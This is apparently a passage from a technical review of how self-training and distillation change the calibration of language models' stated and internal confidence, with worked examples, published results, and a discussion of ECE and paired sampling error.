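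If self-training data include stated percentages, keeping only examples with correct answers can remove most of the low ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state how often its own samples agreed. The first attempt kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the target percentages were high, and the training failed. When all 2,000 questions were included, the model's stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones on new questions, but the model wrote only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 points.

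### One question, four readings

In an invented example, a model answers "Sydney" when asked which of Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth is the capital of Australia. Self-training squares the probabilities of the option letters, the sampled answers and the self-check, but the model still writes "70%" as its confidence.

| Reading for "Sydney" | Before | After | What a user could believe afterwards, if the reading is calibrated |
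|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 0.60 | 0.79 | Answers with this option probability are right 79% of the time |
| Share of 50 samples | 0.62 | 0.80 | Majority answers with this much agreement are right 80% of the time |
| P(True) | 0.45 | 0.40 | Answers with this self-check are wrong more often than right |
| Stated percentage | 70% | 70% | Answers stated at 70% are right 70% of the time |

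Without a calibration check, the user can conclude much less. The sample share shows that asking again will produce "Sydney" about four times in five. The option probability shows which letter the model gives the most probability, and how much. P(True) shows that the model gives "false" more probability than "true" when judging the answer, and the stated percentage shows only what the model tends to write. The correct answer is Canberra. Before training, a program that accepts answers above 0.75 would have sent "Sydney" to a person, but it would now accept it if it used option probability or sample share.

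All four readings could be calibrated and still differ on this question, because each one groups it with a different set of other questions. But if the readings cover the same answers over a whole test, the mean of each calibrated reading must equal the accuracy of those answers. So if two readings differ by 30 points on average, at least one of them is miscalibrated.

A model's stated confidence often disagrees with its option probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for 30 models on eight classification tasks in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. The question-by-question correlation averaged only 0.135. One reason was that instruction-tuned models often had option probabilities close to 1 on nearly every question, which left little variation to correlate with stated confidence. Sharpening also pushes option probabilities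 toward 1, so the two measures may agree even less after self-training.

How well each confidence measure is calibrated also depends on the model. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek, P(True) had the highest ECE, at 0.133, because it averaged 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right. For Sonnet, agreement with three further samples had the highest ECE, at 0.144. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE for both models, at 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, in four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three further samples repeated the wrong answer.

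### Calibration relative to a grouping of answers

The fullest study of sample agreement is the one by Nakkiran and colleagues. They define calibration relative to the grouping function $B$. Write $a^*$ for the answer class with the highest probability $\pi(a^* \mid x)$, and $y$ for a correct response. The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{B(x,y) = a^*\} - \pi(a^* \mid x) \;\big|\; \pi(a^* \mid x)\big] = 0$$

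which is the ordinary definition of calibration applied to groups of responses. A model can pass this test under one grouping and fail it under another. Grouping by meaning makes it a test of factual confidence, while grouping by exact wording would test whether the model predicts how a reference answer is phrased.

Under any grouping, calibration is equivalent to what they call local loss optimality, the property described earlier that no adjustment based on confidence can lower the log loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by $e^{t}$ and rescales, where $t$ may depend on the confidence. A short calculation shows why the two properties coincide. On questions where the model has confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the adjustment changes the average log loss by

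$$\Delta(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{t}) - a\,t$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and no adjustment helps because the curve is convex. In the earlier example of 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best adjustment saves 0.023 nats.

Nakkiran and colleagues add two steps, which they only partly prove, to explain why pretraining should produce calibration. First, they assume that pretraining, which minimises log loss, makes every easily learned improvement. Second, they ask when this adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes token by token, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first token onward. A small added computation can do this if the model can estimate, at every point, the probability that its response will end in its top answer. This requires the model to predict its own answers, but not to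 identify the correct one.

The argument yields three predictions:

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated over meanings.
2. Training with rewards or preferences can break this calibration, because it does not minimise log loss.
3. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

The tests covered base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others. The math questions came from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level problems, and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples in the required style. On the factual questions, a language model judged which sampled answers meant the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration error with a smoothed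 version of ECE, which avoids sharp bin edges.

| Model and style of answer | Factual questions | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, a word or a sentence | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base, step by step | Not tested | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, a word or a sentence | Usually overconfident | Usually overconfident | Usually overconfident |
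| Instruction-tuned, step by step | Not tested | Underconfident | Overconfident |

In the mathematics columns, the same base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself did not cause the miscalibration. The bottom row matters most for self-training on reasoning because the direction of the error depended on problem difficulty. A developer who tested only on GSM8K might conclude that an instruction-tuned model had room to become more confident, when it was already overconfident on harder problems.

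Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter predicted this distribution well. Both the predictions and the calibration were poor for step-by-step answers. This test needs no answer key, but using it to forecast calibration depends on the assumption about pretraining.

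Self-training can break that assumption even when it uses log loss. Fine-tuning minimises the loss on whichever of the model's own responses are kept, so the theorem then concerns agreement with those responses rather than with the truth. Under majority-vote selection, the loss is lowest when the model has 100% confidence in the majority answer, even if that answer is wrong. With unfiltered samples drawn at temperature 1, the kept responses follow the model's existing answer distribution, so the loss does not systematically push the model towards higher confidence.

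The study covers only sample agreement, so a developer cannot use its results to judge whether P(True) or a stated percentage is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on questions built around common misconceptions, which the model's training text may repeat.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

P(True) and stated percentages depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six instruction-tuned models the same answers in two ways, as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and they presented each of the four options as the answer in turn.

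| Reading | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Seven-step verbal scale, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The effect appeared for both right and wrong answers, on open questions, and, more weakly, in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The percentage prompts differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the difference in percentages may partly reflect the phrasing.

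Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so confidence across them should add up to 100%. The total averaged about 198% to 315%, depending on how confidence was measured, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

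*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that part of a model's preference for its own answers remains when the answers are unattributed. On questions that a model had got wrong, its stated confidence in its own answer was 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct one. Moving an answer into the user's message cannot correct this, because the model still finds that answer plausible.

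For a self-trained model, the developer should present answers the same way before and after training. Otherwise a change of format could raise P(True) by 15 points and look like an effect of training. Measuring confidence under both presentations would also help. Self-training repeatedly reinforces text the model wrote in its own role, so it might strengthen the model's preference for its own answers, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test this. If confidence rises only when the answers appear as the model's own, training has changed how the model rates itself more than how it rates the answers.

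Self-training also changes which answers the model gives, so a rise in P(True) may partly reflect better answers. To separate the two effects, the developer can have both versions rate both sets of answers, all presented as the user's. In this invented example, the figures are mean P(True):

| | Answers from before training | Answers from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the earlier version | 0.70 | 0.73 |
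| Rated by the later version | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The model's confidence in its own answers rose from 0.70 to 0.85, but the later version also assigns 0.82 to the earlier version's answers. The accuracy of those answers cannot have changed, so the rise from 0.70 to 0.82 adds 12 points to the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the earlier version's average confidence in them matched their accuracy, the later version is overconfident about them by 12 points.

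### How much the prompt matters

Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, they measured the average probability of the answer's tokens, which is related to option probability but applies to open-ended answers. This measure averaged 0.149 after a bare question and was usually underconfident. It averaged 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure, and was always overconfident.

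AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change was more than a shift in level. Most of it came from the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" made little difference. When the models chose a letter from listed options, the prompt mattered much less for four of the five, which is one reason to prefer option probability.

Stated confidence also depends on the prompt and on the wording of the answer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number. In a study of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with option probability. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence was 11 points higher for an answer's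 standard name than for a less common but equally correct one.

Small changes in wording have smaller effects, but they can still alter decisions. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that wording also affected self-checks in some settings, most clearly on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, though it compared only two variants.

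There is also evidence that confidence scores are stable under small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two near-identical requests for a confidence score on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. But a correlation does not detect a uniform shift in the scores. If the second wording had added ten points to every score, the correlation would have been perfect and the overconfidence gap ten points larger.

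Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and found most of them fairly robust to rewording. A more common fault was that the estimates hardly changed when the answer's meaning did. In a simulation, they gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of answering that question correctly. Although this score ignored the answers, it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A self-check with this fault may look well calibrated over a test set but be unable to tell a model's right answer from its wrong one on the same question.

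### Rules for the choice

The developer should test the confidence reading that will be used. If a program passes answers to a person when the model's stated percentage is below 80%, the developer should test the calibration of that percentage, since a good result for option probability doesn't show that the stated percentage is calibrated. If the next training round takes its labels from a majority vote, the developer needs to test the sample share. If the next round keeps solutions that the model itself approves, the developer needs to test P(True), presenting the solutions exactly as the training loop does.

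Developers should choose a confidence reading before training, because a developer who waits until afterward can pick whichever reading looks best. In the Sydney example, P(True) fell, and reporting it alone would hide a rise of 19 points in option probability. Developers should also try the reading on the earlier version before training, because some readings are not worth using. For Qwen3-1.7B on a hard multiple-choice test, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.47 for P(True), slightly worse than chance. The quarter of answers with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. The trial can also supply a right and a wrong answer to the same question, to check that the reading responds to the difference.

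Both versions need the same questions, sampling settings and full prompt, and the same rules for grouping answers and marking them correct. The full prompt includes the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Adding the template, without any training, raised the ECE of option probabilities by 2.7 points on average for the instruction-tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

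If the self-trained version will be deployed with a new prompt or a lower temperature, the developer should also run the earlier version under those settings. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of training with the effect of the settings. The developer also has to set any acceptance threshold under the new settings, because Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

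## Comparing the rise in confidence with the rise in accuracy

Once the developer has chosen a confidence reading, the main test of self-training is a subtraction. The developer runs both versions of the model on the same held-out questions and finds the mean confidence and accuracy of each, $C_0$ and $A_0$ before training and $C_1$ and $A_1$ after. The overconfidence gap then changes by

$$\Delta\text{Gap} = (C_1 - A_1) - (C_0 - A_0) = (C_1 - C_0) - (A_1 - A_0)$$

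which is the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy. Published evaluations often leave this calculation out. As Li, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, researchers usually judge these training methods by final-answer accuracy alone.

### The level of the gap and its change

In this invented example, training adds 20 points of confidence and 5 points of accuracy to three models that start out differently.

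| Start | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 50% → 70% | 70% → 75% | −20 → −5 | +15 |
| Calibrated | 60% → 80% | 60% → 65% | 0 → +15 | +15 |
| Overconfident | 75% → 95% | 60% → 65% | +15 → +30 | +15 |

In all three rows, training raised confidence by 15 points more than it raised accuracy. Whether a user can trust the model's confidence after training depends on the final gap between the two, which differs by row. Training made the confidence of the initially underconfident model more trustworthy and that of the other two less so.

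The warranted rise in confidence is the final accuracy minus the initial confidence, $A_1 - C_0$. This is 25 points for the underconfident model, so its whole 20-point rise was warranted. It is 5 points for the calibrated model and −10 points for the overconfident model, so the overconfident model's confidence should have fallen.

The gap between confidence and accuracy can also shrink during training and still be large afterwards. If a model's confidence goes from 90% to 97% while its accuracy goes from 30% to 50%, the gap shrinks from 60 to 47 points. Training has not made the model more overconfident on average, but a user who trusts an answer because the model shows 97% confidence will be wrong about half the time. The developer therefore needs to report both the change in the gap and the gap that remains, and can also recalibrate the earlier version first so that the comparison starts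 from a gap of zero.

### How a teacher that has seen the answer passes on confidence

The study of on-policy self-distillation by Zhang and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the level with the change. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool-use tasks, in which the model chooses a function and fills in its inputs. Every response ended with a stated confidence between 0 and 1.

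In a method called SDFT, the extra material in the teacher's prompt, $z$, was the reference response from the dataset. In another, SDPO, it was one of the model's own attempts that had passed an automatic check. Training minimised the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher at every token of the student's response:

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)$$

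This divergence is large wherever the student gives probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives "1.0" a 98% probability and "0.8" a 2% probability for the confidence figure. A student that writes each half the time has a loss of 1.27 nats, compared with 0.02 nats for one that always writes "1.0". Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, also find that the reverse divergence makes a student's outputs less diverse.

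Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting certainty is unearned. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance of success given the extra material as well. If $z$ carries information about correctness, no function of the question alone can reproduce $\mu_T$, because the same question can come with different material. The teacher's responses are also less varied. For a response $A$, the chain rule for entropy gives

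$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

where the last term is the information that $z$ provides about the response. Finally, the developer picks material that helps, so $\mu_T$ is higher than $\mu$ on average, and the student learns to imitate a confidence that is too high for a model without that material.

The overconfidence comes from this last step. Suppose a student answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and $z$ correctly labels each response "right" or "wrong". The teacher's confidence could then be 100% for the right responses and 0% for the wrong ones. The teacher would have far more information than the student, but its confidence would average 40%, which is what the student's should be. If $z$ is instead always a correct solution and the teacher's confidence is 100% every time, the average is 60 points too high.

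A teacher given the solution could assign low confidence to a wrong response from the student. The published SDFT prompt makes this less likely because its demonstration ends with a confidence of 1.0, which the teacher can copy.

This argument predicts the level of confidence after training, which should be close to 100%. It does not predict that the gap will grow. If confidence does reach 100%, the gap changes by

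$$(1 - C_0) - (A_1 - A_0)$$

so it grows only if the model's initial confidence was further from 100% than the accuracy it gained.

### Confidence rose, but the gap shrank

Zhang and colleagues' figures show that distillation narrowed the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons. Confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. In the first version of the study, from April 2026, however, they wrote that distillation had widened the gap in almost all settings.

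| Model and task | Method | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | SDFT | 89.7% → 97.2% | 31.0% → 49.1% | +58.7 → +48.1 | −10.6 |
| Qwen, chemistry | SDPO | 89.7% → 93.5% | 31.0% → 80.6% | +58.7 → +12.9 | −45.8 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 97.1% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 67.6% | +32.4 → +32.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDPO | 97.1% → 97.3% | 64.7% → 66.2% | +32.4 → +31.1 | −1.3 |
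| Olmo, chemistry | SDFT | 83.1% → 88.2% | 33.8% → 45.2% | +49.3 → +43.0 | −6.3 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDPO | 83.1% → 94.9% | 33.8% → 63.0% | +49.3 → +31.9 | −17.4 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 91.1% → 98.1% | 54.4% → 67.6% | +36.7 → +30.5 | −6.2 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDPO | 91.1% → 98.5% | 54.4% → 68.0% | +36.7 → +30.5 | −6.2 |

The trained models are still overconfident by 13 to 48 points, which fits the argument about the teacher. But the untrained models were even more overconfident, so the figures are not evidence that distillation increased overconfidence.

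A model that starts near full confidence is a poor test of whether training inflates confidence, because its confidence has little room to rise. Qwen began the chemistry test with a confidence of 89.7%, which could rise by at most 10.3 points, while SDFT raised its accuracy by 18.1 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy would have shrunk even if the trained model had claimed 100% confidence on every question. The same arithmetic rules out a wider gap in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, the gap could have grown by at most 5.5 points (Olmo on chemistry with SDFT) and 1.4 points (Qwen on tool use with SDPO).

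The claim that calibration got worse has more support if we divide the true error rate by the rate implied by the model's confidence. Before training, Qwen's confidence on chemistry implied that 10.3% of its answers were wrong, but 69.0% were, which is 6.7 times as many. After SDFT, the implied error rate was 2.8% and the true rate was 50.9%, or 18 times as high. This ratio rose in seven of the eight comparisons, though only slightly for Qwen on tool use with SDPO. It fell for Qwen on chemistry with SDPO, from 6.7 to 3.0.

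The ratio matters to a developer who uses the error rate implied by confidence to set a threshold. When confidence is near 100%, though, the ratio depends heavily on the third decimal place of the confidence value. Zhang and colleagues report the Qwen tool-use model's mean confidence after SDFT as 0.996 in one table and 0.999 in another, which give ratios of 81 and 324.

Sampling error also limits what the comparisons can show. The accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 210 chemistry questions and 68 tool-use tasks. On 68 tasks, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 5.8 points, and Qwen's gain from SDFT is only two tasks. Chance could explain any of the tool-use changes in the gap. The three changes of more than ten points, all on chemistry, are much stronger evidence that the gap shrank.

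Confidence can also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones while the gap stays nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues measure this separation with strict pairwise ranking, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ties count as zero, rather than as half as in AUROC. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT cut the measure from 0.396 to 0.085, probably because the model now gave almost every answer the same confidence. The measure fell in one other comparison and rose in the remaining six.

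### Replacing the teacher's confidence figure

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix in which the teacher still guides the reasoning but no longer sets the confidence figure. The model attempts each training question eight times without help, and a checker counts the correct attempts. If three of the eight are correct, the developer inserts a confidence of 0.375 into both the student's response and the teacher's prompt, then trains as before.

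| Model and task | Method | Accuracy without → with fix | Gap without → with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | +48.1 → −11.8 |
| Qwen, chemistry | SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | +12.9 → −3.3 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | +32.0 → −0.7 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | +31.1 → −5.7 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | +43.0 → +8.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | +31.9 → +22.7 |
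| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | +30.5 → +17.0 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | +30.5 → +11.0 |

Accuracy differs by less than five points in every row, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. This comparison is better evidence for the argument about the teacher than the comparison with the untrained models, because here the confidence target changes while accuracy stays almost the same.

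The fix overcorrected Qwen on chemistry, leaving it underconfident by 11.8 points. On tool use with SDFT, the gap between Qwen's confidence and accuracy almost closed, but its ECE was still 0.228, so errors in opposite directions must have cancelled out. Models trained on four attempts or fewer stayed overconfident, and with a single attempt the target can only be 0 or 1.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

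Several other studies report that calibration worsened during training on a model's own outputs. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, find that GRPO often makes models overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers.

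That figure is not ordinary ECE. Ma and colleagues call it positive calibration error, and it includes only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They introduced it because ECE can fall during training merely because accuracy rises. Their results, averaged over five benchmarks, depend on both the error measure and the confidence reading:

| Confidence reading | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error |
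|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 |
| Stated percentage | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 |

Three of the four error figures fell, and the one that rose, positive calibration error, is hard to interpret. By the published definition, it leaves out some of the terms in ECE and so can never exceed it, yet the reported value of 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. Ma and colleagues probably averaged only over answers in overconfident bins. If so, the figure can rise just because mildly overconfident answers have become calibrated and dropped out of the average.

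The published formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but the mean confidence before training was about 0.88, which is implausibly high for such a product over a long solution. The reported figure is more likely an average per token, which does not estimate how often the answer is right.

We also cannot work out the signed gap from the published figures. On AIME 2024, Ma and colleagues report that mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, while accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. These confidence and accuracy figures must come from different measurements, because subtracting them gives a gap of 60.5 points before training, and the gap cannot exceed ECE, which was 0.461 (46.1 points) on that benchmark.

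Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. Raising accuracy makes correct responses more probable, and these tend to be the more confident ones, so mean confidence rises too. But they treat accuracy as fixed when they derive the effect on calibration error.

If accuracy is allowed to rise, the conclusion can reverse. Take a single training question, and suppose that the model states its confidence in the response and that training can change each response's probability independently. Let $A$ be the chance of a right response and $d$ the difference between the mean stated confidence of right and wrong responses. Training for accuracy changes the probability $p(y)$ of each response at a rate of $p(y)(r_y - A)$, where $r_y$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Summing over responses gives

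$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A(1-A), \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = d\,A(1-A), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{Gap}}{dt} = -(1-d)\,A(1-A)$$

Because $d$ is at most 1, the gap on that question cannot grow. If right responses average 95% confidence and wrong ones 90%, confidence rises a twentieth as fast as accuracy. This reasoning does not apply to token probabilities, which training raises directly, or to questions outside the training set, where confidence may rise without a gain in accuracy.

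### Varying the entropy coefficient

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied how much entropy Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost during GRPO training by adding the model's average token entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. A positive coefficient keeps outputs varied, and a negative one speeds up the loss of entropy. They compared the average log probability per token of right and wrong responses.

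Training made both kinds of response more probable and narrowed the difference between them. The effect was strongest with a coefficient of −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The drop in entropy followed the same order, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that it may be related to miscalibration.

Part of this agreement follows from the definitions, because the average negative log probability of a model's own tokens estimates its token entropy. A model that loses more entropy must therefore give its own responses higher probabilities, whether or not it is overconfident. The narrower difference between right and wrong responses is more informative, but it concerns discrimination rather than calibration. Jin and colleagues did not compare a confidence figure with accuracy, so we cannot tell from the ordering which of the models, if any, was calibrated.

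Two other runs in the same study come closer to holding accuracy constant. In one, the model learned only from tokens with positive advantages, and in the other only from tokens with negative advantages. Their sampled accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%, but their token entropy was 0.015 and 0.884 nats. Accuracy therefore cannot account for the difference in token entropy. Token entropy alone does not establish whether the models' mean confidence in their answers also differed, but if it differed by more than a fraction of a point, at most one of the models could have been calibrated.

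### Two models that diverged after fine-tuning

In a study of calibration in self-improving models, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same data and tested both on MMLU. Llama-2-7B-chat became more accurate and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell. The reasoning model's accuracy dropped below that of every other method they tried, and its ECE was among the highest.

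Accuracy changed for both models, and ECE moved in the opposite direction each time. This could happen without any change in confidence. A model that always gives 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.45 at 45% accuracy and 0.55 at 35%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the data did not suit the stronger model, which would explain its loss of accuracy. The data came from an earlier study of self-correction, so the experiment does not directly test training on a model's own outputs.

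The rest of their evidence for growing overconfidence comes from asking the models to criticise and revise their answers several times. Between the first and fifth rounds, high-confidence answers became less accurate. This drop is a better sign of overconfidence than ECE alone, but repeated prompting does not change a model's weights, so the result is not evidence of what self-training does.

### Comparisons at nearly constant accuracy

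When accuracy barely changes, almost all of a rise in confidence adds to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Some published comparisons come close to this condition. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the stated confidence of models from the Qwen2.5-32B family on factual questions. The study by Zhang and colleagues includes two more cases, one in which they trained a model on one task and tested it on another, and one in which they trained it on both tasks in turn.

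| Comparison | Accuracy | Calibration measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned version against one fine-tuned on reasoning | 17.4% → 17.5% | ECE 0.591 → 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned version against one trained by reinforcement learning | 17.4% → 17.1% | ECE 0.591 → 0.600 |
| Olmo, trained on tool use and tested on chemistry | 33.8% → 32.9% | Gap +49.3 → +57.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on chemistry and then tool use, tested on tool use | 64.7% → 64.7% | Gap +32.4 → +35.2 points |

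Olmo is the clearest case of unwarranted confidence. After SDFT on tool use, its confidence on chemistry rose by 7.2 points while its accuracy fell by about one point. The rise for Qwen3-8B is smaller than the sampling error on 68 tasks, but its confidence scores could then indicate almost no doubt, since their mean was 99.9% and the strict pairwise ranking was zero.

The factual-question results are weaker evidence about self-training because the version fine-tuned on reasoning was trained on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1, and the version trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same ECE as the instruction-tuned one.

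In the larger DeepSeek models, by contrast, confidence seems to have fallen after further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 had an accuracy of 27.5% and an ECE of 0.496, while R1, which had the further training, had an accuracy of 34.6% and an ECE of 0.317. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by about 18 points. Accuracy rose by only 7 points, so mean confidence must have fallen by about 11.

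Tu and colleagues calculated these figures only on questions that both models had tried to answer. This restriction matters because the instruction-tuned 32B model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the one trained by reinforcement learning only 63. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 400 of 1,000 questions before training, with 65% confidence and 60% accuracy. After training, its confidence and accuracy on those 400 are the same, but it also answers the other 600, with 50% confidence and 20% accuracy. The overall gap between its confidence and accuracy grows from 5 to 20 points, entirely because of the newly attempted questions. The developer should report the gap separately for the shared questions and the newly attempted ones.

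A developer can also hold accuracy constant within a single comparison by keeping only the questions to which both versions give the same answer. Suppose 480 of 600 questions remain, 72% of the answers to them are right, and mean confidence has risen from 66% to 86%. Because accuracy is fixed, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) grows by the full 20 points, from −6 to +14. The first six points of the rise were still warranted, because they brought confidence up to accuracy. The earlier version will often look underconfident on such questions, because an answer that stays the same after training is more likely to be right than one that changes.

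### What ECE adds and hides

ECE ignores whether a model is underconfident or overconfident, so it can improve while a model moves from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial models on the chemistry questions, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had a mean confidence of 60.8% and an accuracy of 63.3%, while GPT-5.4 had a mean confidence of 80.2% and an accuracy of 72.9%. The gap went from −2.5 points, which is underconfidence, to +7.3 points, which is overconfidence, yet ECE improved from 0.106 to 0.080.

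ECE also depends on the bins. In the ten-question example from the first section, ECE was 0.274 with bins of width 0.1, but it would be 0.094, the same size as the overall gap, with a single bin covering every answer. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Two studies that use different bins may therefore report different ECE values for identical answers.

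In small samples, ECE is biased upwards. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin will differ from the confidence by chance, and the absolute value turns every difference into a positive error. For a bin of $n_b$ answers with confidence $p$, the expected error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}$$

If a calibrated model's answers are spread evenly over ten bins, its expected calibration error (ECE) will average about 0.04 on 600 questions, 0.10 on 100 and 0.12 on 68. Qwen's ECE on tool use was still 0.228 after the fix, but it was measured on 68 tasks, so chance may account for much of it.

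This bias does not always cancel when the developer compares two versions. Suppose self-training moves the calibrated model with evenly spread confidences to 95% confidence on every question, and the trained model is right 95% of the time. Its answers now all fall in one bin, so the average ECE on 600 questions drops from 0.04 to 0.007. Calibration appears to have improved, although both versions are perfectly calibrated.

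### Sampling error and paired intervals

The overconfidence gap has no such bias, but it does have sampling error, most of which comes from accuracy. With 600 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{600}} = 0.02$$

or two points, so a 95% interval extends about four points either way. If the developer tested the two versions on separate sets of 600 questions, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.8 points.

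Using the same questions reduces this error, because many of them are easy or hard for both versions. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 65% because 54 answers change from wrong to right and 24 change from right to wrong. The standard error of the five-point gain is then about 1.5 points. For the change in the gap, the developer computes

$$d_i = (\hat{p}_{i,1} - r_{i,1}) - (\hat{p}_{i,0} - r_{i,0})$$

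for each question, where the last subscript marks the later or earlier version. The mean of these values is $\Delta\text{Gap}$, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is its standard error.

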